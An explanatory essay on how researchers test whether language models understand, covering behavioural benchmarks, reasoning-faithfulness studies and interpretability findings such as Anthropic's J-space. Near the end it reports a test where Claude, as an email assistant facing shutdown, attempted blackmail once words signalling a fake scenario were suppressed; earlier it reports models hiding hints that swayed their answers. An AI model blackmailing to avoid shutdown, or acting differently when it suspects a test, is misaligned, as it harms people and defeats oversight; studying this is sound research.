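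Researchers can test whether training does so. Millière and Buckner discuss models trained only on text in which each verb is right next to its subject. A model could do well on such text by making the verb agree with the nearest noun. But the models also chose the right verb when many words separated it from its subject, so they had learned something closer to the grammatical rule.

The objection that a model only matches patterns is too vague until someone says which patterns. "Answers that contain the word 'always' are usually wrong" is a pattern, and a pupil who relies on it in an exam doesn't understand the subject. But "a + b = b + a" is a pattern too, and recognising it in new cases is part of understanding addition.

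### What a list of numbers can represent

At each layer, a language model represents the token it is processing as a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vector marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Nobody could tell by reading the numbers that they had anything to do with cakes, for example. It can therefore seem obvious that the process contains only arithmetic and no thoughts about anything.

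Beckmann and Butlin describe a common view among researchers, that a model's features correspond to directions in this space. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may at first include features related to both animals and sport. To see how this could work, imagine vectors of only two numbers, and suppose that the direction for sport is (0.8, −0.6) and the direction for animals is (0.6, 0.8). To find how strongly a vector expresses a feature, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. If the vector for "bat" is (1.4, 0.2), then

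sport = 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.0

animals = 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.0.

The word is equally close to both meanings. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention might change the vector to (1.6, −1.2). The sport feature is then 2.0 and the animal feature is 0, which resolves the ambiguity.

Neither number in the vector stands for sport or animals on its own. The first goes up with both, so anyone watching only that number would think it responded to an odd mixture of things. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent many more features than its vectors have numbers, which makes the vectors even harder to interpret.

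Brains also spread information over many cells. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys' brains while the animals reached in different directions. Each neuron fired most for one direction and less for directions further away from it. A neuron that preferred movement straight ahead would fire about equally for reaches 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right, so its firing alone couldn't distinguish them. But the researchers could work out where the arm was going by combining many neurons, giving more weight to those that fired more strongly. Neuroscientists call this a population code. It shows that a state can carry precise information even when none of its parts has a clear meaning, though it doesn't show that language models and brains have the same representations.

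A state that is hard for people to read may still have content, just as an encrypted letter does. As in the example of the frog and the flies, what matters is whether the system uses information that the state carries. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) adds that this information should enable behaviour that holds up when circumstances change slightly, and that the state should be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. On Yetman's account, these conditions are together enough for the state to represent something.

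A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to find her way. If she could use it only to mop up spilt milk, she wouldn't be using the information it contains. The map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink for her, because that information doesn't affect where she walks.

Yetman's conditions don't require that an outsider be able to read the state, and they explain why being able to read it isn't enough. A researcher might find a direction that tracks whether a text is about sport, even though the model never uses it, like the ink on the map. To test whether the model uses it, she could remove the sport direction from the vector for "bat" and see whether the model starts writing about caves. Researchers have done experiments of this kind on real models.

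Yetman doesn't claim that such representations amount to concepts or understanding. Someone might accept that a model represents nuts and still ask whether it represents enough about them, and uses that information widely enough, to understand why your sister can't eat marzipan. That question is hard to answer because the model's states are hard to read. But brains are hard to read too, and people could tell whether a cook had understood a warning about nuts long before anyone had recorded a neuron.

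## Which tests of outputs can tell one process from another?

A test of outputs can reveal something about the process if rival processes would lead to different outputs, as in the bumblebee experiment. A cook who has understood a warning about a guest and nuts will leave the marzipan off the cake, but so will a cook who has only learned never to give this guest marzipan. You could tell them apart by asking for a praline filling, which contains hazelnuts or almonds.

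### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the ability that the test's designers want to measure. Suppose a pupil called Clara has to say which of two fractions is larger, and answers all twenty questions correctly. If every fraction on the test has 1 on top, as 1/3 and 1/5 do, she may understand fractions, or she may just pick the one with the smaller number underneath. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the test items but isn't the rule the designers had in mind. Her teacher could investigate in four ways:

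- altering the problems, because the shortcut would lead Clara to say that 1/5 is larger than 3/7
- studying her errors, because carelessness would scatter them, while the shortcut would make her wrong on every pair like 1/5 and 3/7
- trying a new kind of task, because the shortcut can't help her mark 1/3 on a ruler
- asking her what rule she used

Performance can also understate competence. A pupil who can't read the teacher's handwriting may get every question wrong and still understand fractions.

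### Altered problems

If a model may have memorised a test from its training data, researchers can write new items, or change old ones so that the memorised answer is wrong.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered standard tests of whether someone can keep track of other people's beliefs. In one test, a character finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. Pi and colleagues replied in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) that models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent bag recognises what is in it. This failure shows a gap in common sense about seeing, but not necessarily in tracking beliefs.

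Michal Kosinski, whose claims about language models Ullman disputed, made his own test stricter. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), he counted a task as solved only if the model also got seven variants right, including some where the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the 40 tasks. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies. Success with the transparent bag would be weaker evidence today, because Ullman's stories have been public since 2023 and may be in the training data.

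In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models by making puzzles longer instead of rewording them. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One short procedure works for any number of discs, but n discs take 2^n − 1 moves, so seven take 127 and ten take 1,023. The researchers reported that the models' accuracy collapsed as the number of discs grew, even when the prompt contained the procedure. Alex Lawsen replied that writing out every move could exceed a model's length limit, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

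Both sides were partly right. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models easily solved large river-crossing puzzles that had solutions, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by having separate runs of a language model vote on each move. Failure on long puzzles is poor evidence that a system lacks the procedure. If a system makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten discs without an error is 0.999^1023, or about 36 per cent.

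### Right answers from unintended rules

Asking for the rule along with the answer can reveal shortcuts that don't show up in a score. The best-known study of this kind uses puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the engineer François Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, is a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with 30 test grids for each concept, or 480 in all.

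In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They presented the grids either as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour, or as images. The models had to give both the finished grid and the rule. The team compared their responses with answers and rules from people in Moskvichev's study, who had seen images. With digits, o3 completed up to 77 per cent of the grids correctly, compared with 73 per cent for people.

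The team then graded the rules by hand. One member classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or inconsistent with them. A second member reviewed the classification, and the group discussed any disagreement. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the numbers that occurred least often. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it relied on the size of the numbers, which were arbitrary codes for colours. When four members independently graded 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average.

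The table shows the results with digits when the models could also run Python code. The last four columns divide up the right answers.

| | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fitted | Rule that didn't fit | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
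| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27 per cent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7 per cent of people's, or 9 per cent excluding human rules that nobody could classify. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people given digits might also have looked for number patterns. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that other researchers had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the rules show that high scores aren't sufficient evidence of it.

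A model's stated rule may also describe its answer without having produced it, even though the rules matched the grids more than 90 per cent of the time. The models didn't seem to have fixed strategies. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time for only 54 to 56 per cent of the puzzles.

When the models received the grids as images, their scores understated what they could do. Even with Python, o3 completed only 29 per cent of the grids correctly, but it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. It often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

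In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and ?. Over two runs, GPT-5.2, a newer model, scored 77 and 81 per cent with digits but 63 and 67 per cent with symbols. The intended rules don't depend on which symbols are used, so some of the model's success probably depended on the familiar digits. But most of its success remained after the change, which is hard to explain by number tricks alone.

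### New puzzles for the same concepts

In November 2026 a team that included some of the same researchers published a larger test in *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026). They were concerned that the old puzzles had been public for three years and had only three test grids each, so they wrote a program that makes new puzzles by combining a layout, a way of picking out objects and an action, such as recolouring everything inside a box. The program generated 1,600 puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. The team checked them all by hand and corrected the 6 per cent that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples.

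The best of the eight open-weight models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63 per cent of the grids correctly. It got at least one of the ten grids right for 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 per cent. A model that has found the rule should apply it to every grid, so many of Qwen's right answers may have come from partial rules or shortcuts. But slips in applying the right rule would have a similar effect. A model that knew every rule but applied it correctly to only 90 per cent of the grids would get all ten right for only 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, of the puzzles.

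The eight models averaged 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC and 31 per cent on the new puzzles. The models may have done better on the original partly because they had memorised some of its puzzles, but some of the new puzzles are probably also harder. Counting puzzles, for example, now require the solver to draw the count as coloured stripes over the grid. Qwen3.5-27B scored 33 per cent on these and 83 per cent on puzzles about finding the centre.

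Three examples may also be too few for some learners. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle, and it got all ten grids right for only 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so for 58 per cent.

The two studies don't show whether models have come to rely less on unintended rules. Beger and colleagues graded the rules of commercial models and compared them with people's. Mondorf and colleagues scored the answers of open-weight models and then looked for shared concepts inside the models. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

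### Predicting what people choose

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model designed to behave like a participant in a psychology experiment. The researchers made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. Each record contains the instructions and what one participant saw and did, and the model was trained to predict each choice.

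The team tested Centaur on participants whose records it had not seen. Centaur's logarithmic scores convert to a typical probability of about 64 per cent for the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for specialised psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also transferred to some new cases. It had learned from a game in which spaceships look for treasure on distant planets, and it still beat the specialised model when the same game involved magic carpets.

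Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people's choices best and deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of what each participant saw and chose. In another version, they replaced the instructions and told Centaur to always choose the letter J. In both versions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still did better on two. Its predictions were best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them.

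Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions. Its failure to choose J when told to is weak evidence for this, because Centaur was trained to predict what people did, not to follow instructions. If a record shows somebody choosing different letters, predicting J every time would be a mistake. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, describing Centaur as reading a story about someone in an experiment and predicting how it continues, rather than taking part itself.

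The version with only the choices is more revealing, because a string of letters gives almost no information about the task. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Someone who tends to repeat a choice, for example, is easier to predict whatever the task is. When Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks. A close fit to people's choices can therefore reflect general habits rather than how people deal with a particular problem.

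A harder test lets Centaur make all the choices itself, with no human record to continue. Binz and colleagues reported that, in a game of choosing between two options, it earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) disputes this, reporting that Centaur failed to reproduce the effects that such games were designed to measure. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, where the rule changes without warning, Centaur also kept following the old rule far more often than people do.

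Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on one task when given only a description of the task and no special training. They argue that such a fit doesn't show a model shares people's mechanisms. Centaur may still be useful for prediction. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but not refuted the project, since they tested only four tasks.

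### Patterns of error

People often make the same mistakes. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who solved 80 to 90 per cent of them on average. Their wrong answers were often identical, even when they had built the grids in different ways. They had apparently misunderstood the examples in the same way. A machine with the same score but different mistakes would probably be using different rules.

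Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, compared 97 people with AI agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 short tasks. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers then trained a classifier on details of how they played, such as whether a player sticks with a choice after winning, which items in a list she forgets and in what order she clicks on the parts of a picture. On those 13 tasks, the classifier could tell a random person from a random agent about 88 per cent of the time. A classifier that used only scores was right 55 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

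Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, which has an obvious interest in this result. Some of the differences may come from the set-up. The agents received still screenshots and sent commands to software that clicked for them, which could affect the order of clicks regardless of how they solved the task.

Machines can also learn to imitate these details. On three tasks that Centaur could do in text, the average gap between its behaviour and people's was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 or more for the ordinary agents. Rmus and colleagues then trained models to match the human patterns directly, which reduced the gap to 0.22, but it was 0.66 on tasks outside that training. A humanlike pattern of errors is weaker evidence of a humanlike process if someone has trained the machine to produce it, as with the deliberate arithmetic mistakes that Turing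 imagined.

### What a new proof rules out

The surest way to avoid memorised test items is to ask a question that nobody has answered. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, computers cannot efficiently improve on the standard approximate solutions unless they can also solve a huge class of hard problems. Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof has a formal version for the proof checker Lean. It also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

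The system can't have remembered this proof, because no earlier proof existed. It also can't have found the proof by trying random strings of symbols, since a page of 2,000 characters drawn from 100 symbols could be filled in 10^4000 ways. Something must have guided the search, and that is strong evidence of general mathematical ability. The system probably remembered many techniques from published papers, as mathematicians also do.

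We can't tell from the proof what guided the search. One system might see why a certain construction ought to work and then fill in the details. Another might generate thousands of constructions, discard those that fail and keep the one that passes. Both could end up with the same proof, line for line, and Lean would accept it either way. To learn more, mathematicians could, for example, weaken one of the assumptions and ask the system, without letting it run Lean, which step now fails and whether it can be repaired. A system that had grasped why the construction works should do well at this, though a good enough search might too.

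### Asking for reasons

A system's explanation of how it reached its answer can leave out something that influenced the answer, and so can the reasoning that many language models write first. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

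Later studies put hints into the questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced the answers of open-weight models, and separates the reasoning from the final answer that a user would normally read. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88 per cent of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 33 per cent. In 12 per cent, neither did.

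Such figures depend heavily on how researchers count. Keywords can show that a model's reasoning mentions a hint, but not that the model acknowledges the hint's influence. In *Lie to Me* (2026), another study of hints, models acknowledged the hint 70 per cent of the time by one automatic grader's count and 83 per cent by another's.

Written reasoning can also help to produce an answer even when it leaves out something that influenced that answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer by changing one step, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. On school maths problems, which were easy for the model, only 6.5 per cent of changes to the wording carried through to the answer. On harder arithmetic with many steps, 64.5 per cent of changes to the numbers did. Across all their tests, they attribute almost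 all the variation they could explain to difficulty and very little to the kind of change. On easy problems, the model may not need its written steps, or it may have corrected the altered step. On hard ones, the steps seem to work as memory, like the partial results of a long multiplication on paper.

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. In another experiment, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They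 explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases don't observe the cause of their behaviour, but give a reason that would make sense for anyone in their position. Outside observers tend to guess the same reason. A language model may do something similar if it adds numbers in an unusual way but describes the method taught in schools. A plausible explanation from a person or a model is therefore weak evidence of the process behind their behaviour. But a false explanation doesn't show that a system can't reason or understand, since we wouldn't conclude that about the shoppers.

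In 1980 the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they solve a problem, even if they are bad at explaining afterwards why they did something. A pupil who says "carry the one" as she adds is a better guide to her method than a shopper who justifies her choice of stockings. Researchers can check this kind of report more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can change a single step in the model's reasoning and restart it from there.

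## What have researchers found inside models that give human-like answers?

A model's written steps are only the readable part of its process. To produce each token, the network also computes a huge number of internal values, called activations. Researchers with access to the model can record these values, change them and rerun the model, but working out what the activations do is harder.

### Finding information and showing that a model uses it

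Researchers often start with a probe, a small program that they train to read one fact from a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that a text is about politicians. They run it on many texts, label each one, and record the activations x at one layer. The probe then learns a list of weights w and a number b for which

w · x + b

is positive when the text is about politicians and negative when it isn't. If w is (2, −1) and b is −1, for example, the activations (1, 0.5) score 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, while (0.5, 1) score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, warn that the choice of comparison texts matters. If none of them mentions a person, the probe may have learned to detect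 people in general.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a direction in its activations that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When they held the direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

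This shows that the direction can affect what the model writes. But such an extreme value never occurs in normal use, so the result is weaker evidence of what the direction normally does. Replacing one ordinary state with another is a better test.

### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter much of the board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as E3, D3, C5, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even after an opening they had left out of its training data.

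Li compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two friends calling out their Othello moves, and starts calling out legal moves too. The friends find seeds on its perch, arranged like the discs on their board. When they rearrange some of the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

The researchers did much the same with the network. Their probes could read the squares from its activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. When they changed a disc from black to white in the activations, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. These probes were small neural networks themselves, so they might have worked out some of the board rather than just reading it from the activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes like the one above were almost perfect when trained to label discs as "mine"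 and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

This is strong evidence that the network keeps track of the board and uses that information to choose moves. But it seemed to rely on the information less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules work well enough when few squares are empty. Othello is also a small, closed system in which the list of moves determines the state of the board.

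### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict well without representing what a physicist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict very accurately where a planet would go next. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The network got the forces wrong, though the task should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law to predict orbits. The formulas that best fitted its answers made no physical sense and varied from one sample of solar systems to another.

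The network may still have had some model of orbits. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with the force of gravity, and a network that had learned something like Kepler's ellipses could also predict orbits accurately. The test is also indirect, because it measures how easily the network learns a related task and doesn't identify the states that produced its original predictions. But the result is evidence that a network can make accurate predictions without having learned the underlying law.

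The team tested Othello networks in a similar way. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board allowed the same next moves as the real one. The network seemed to have learned to distinguish positions mainly when their legal moves differed. This fits what it was originally trained to do, and it suggests that "the network represents the board" is only partly true.

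### Three ways to add

Arithmetic is useful for comparing processes because people know several methods and the right answer is always clear. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a loop of 113 numbers, where 112 is followed by 0, so 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Beckmann and Queloz explain that this improvement happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions.

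The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. It scores each possible answer c with a quantity like

cos(2πk(55 + 71 − c) / 113),

where k is how many times faster than the basic circle a given circle turns. When k is 1, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. Suppose a second circle turns 20 times as fast. There, 14 scores only 0.44. Another answer, 30, scores 0.998 on the second circle but only 0.59 on the first. Adding the two scores gives 2 for 13, about 1.44 for 14 and about 1.59 for 30. The closest rivals are now 7 and 19, with about 1.87 each. The actual network combined five circles, so that only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

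In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95. The last-digit component was also active when the model had to work out the year of a numbered journal volume, although the text didn't mention addition. But when asked how it got 95, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

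The model's method differs from the one it describes, but it is reasonable. As long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total, the nearest number with the right last digit is the correct answer. If the estimate is too low, say 88, the model will answer 85, which is what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. Even someone studying the model's errors could therefore mistake its method for the pupil's, unless the model sometimes overestimates and answers 105.

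In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) found a less orderly process in several other language models. These models mostly got their answers right by combining many narrow rules, or heuristics, which individual neurons carry out. For example, one neuron might favour totals in the nineties and another totals ending in 5. Neither neuron can add, but enough such rules together usually pick out the right answer.

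A collection of heuristics differs from a lookup table because each rule covers many sums, including new ones. It also isn't much like the school method, since no single procedure covers every case. How much it differs from Claude's method depends partly on how detailed the description is, because Claude's two paths could be described as a neat procedure or as two of the more useful heuristics.

### Words that a model is ready to say

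In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for internal states that a model could put into words if asked. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

As a model processes a token, each layer adds to a running list of numbers, and the model calculates the scores for the next token from the final version of this list. The researchers wanted to know how a small change to the list at an earlier layer would affect the words the model produces, either immediately or later. Suppose that raising one number by 0.1 raises the eventual score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The average effect is then 0.2, or 2 points for each unit of change. The team calculated such effects for every number in the list, averaging over a thousand texts. In symbols,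 the result for each layer is

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer),

where h is the list of numbers. Mathematicians call such a table of effects a Jacobian, so the team named its method the Jacobian lens.

The averaging matters because a state might lead to the word "spider" in one text for an incidental reason. A state that tends to do so across many texts is a better candidate for representing spiders. The lens provides one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers can list the tokens whose directions are most active at any point. The J-space is their name for the states that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

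Researchers can also swap two words in a model's internal state. In a simplified case where the directions for "spider" and "ant" are at right angles, the swap turns a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" into one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

### Testing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties that psychologists associate with conscious thoughts. People can report such thoughts, call them to mind on request, reason with them and use them for many purposes, but don't need them for routine tasks.

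To test the first property, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was active in the J-space just before the answer, and when they replaced it with "rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the J-space with a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. If the J-space worked like that, editing it wouldn't have changed the answer.

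A different direction that also stood for rugby might have worked just as well. To check, the team recorded the model's activations when it was about to discuss a concept, and separated the part inside the J-space from the rest. The part inside made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but exchanging it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Exchanging the rest did so in 5 per cent.

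The model has some control over the J-space. When the researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence. Asking the model to ignore a concept made that concept less active than asking the model to think about it, but more active than not mentioning it. People also have trouble suppressing a thought, as when they try not to think of a white bear.

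The third test is the most relevant to reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. "Spider" was active in the J-space, though it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, replacing the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

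Exchanging the intermediate concept worked best at earlier layers than those where exchanging the answer worked best, which suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "ant" already contained some "six", so that the exchange simply inserted the answer. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 ranked highest first, then 42, then 49.

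The team then used a single exchange in several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers for the capital from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Chinese and the continent from Europe to Asia. If the model had stored a separate representation of France for each question, the edit should have changed at most one answer. The result resembles the middle description of understanding fractions, in which a pupil represents a fraction's size and uses it in many tasks. But across 16 kinds of question, such exchanges worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for small numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

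In the fifth test, the same information led to two different processes. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude kept writing fluent Spanish, so some other representation of the language, outside the J-space, must have guided its writing.

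The researchers found a similar result with line lengths. Claude can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked Claude how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear there, and replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

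### What survives without the J-space

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly. For each token, they removed the ten most active directions across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, find answers in a passage, recognise grammatical sentences and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its score on two-step questions like the one about spiders fell to nearly zero under the strongest suppression. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

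Claude's performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Writing out the steps apparently serves some of the same functions as the J-space.

The results only partly fit a division in which the J-space handles thinking and the rest of the network handles habits. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, yet scores on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA also fell sharply without it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. It would then be true by definition that automatic tasks survive without it. The claim is more informative when researchers classify the tasks before seeing the results, as they could with naming a language and continuing a passage.

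Removing a few words from a model's J-space can also show that an output has more than one cause. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learned that the executive planning to shut it down was having an affair. It didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in the J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour. It still behaved well in the other 167 runs, often giving ethical reasons.

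### Is the J-space like a human workspace?

According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems that operate in parallel and without awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these systems. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels in the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they point to its limited capacity, its role in verbal reports, the many components that read from it, and the division between flexible and routine tasks. They also note that both people and language models can be wrong about how they reached an answer, and mention the model's account of how it did addition.

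They also list several differences. One is that in people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues later found something similar when they mixed the representations of two countries in one sentence. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while later layers settled on one country or the other. The J-space also seemed too large, with about 25 active directions, while people can usually hold only three or four items in mind. But many of the 25 are related words, and when Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.

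Claude differs from humans in other ways too. The brain's workspace depends on loops that keep a thought active, and Dehaene and Naccache expect it to involve specialised neurons, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. Claude also has no body and forms no lasting memories of its conversations. For these reasons, Dehaene and Naccache advise caution about comparisons with the human mind, though they think a machine could in principle be conscious. We can accept that Claude uses "spider" to work out the number of legs without settling whether a machine could be conscious.

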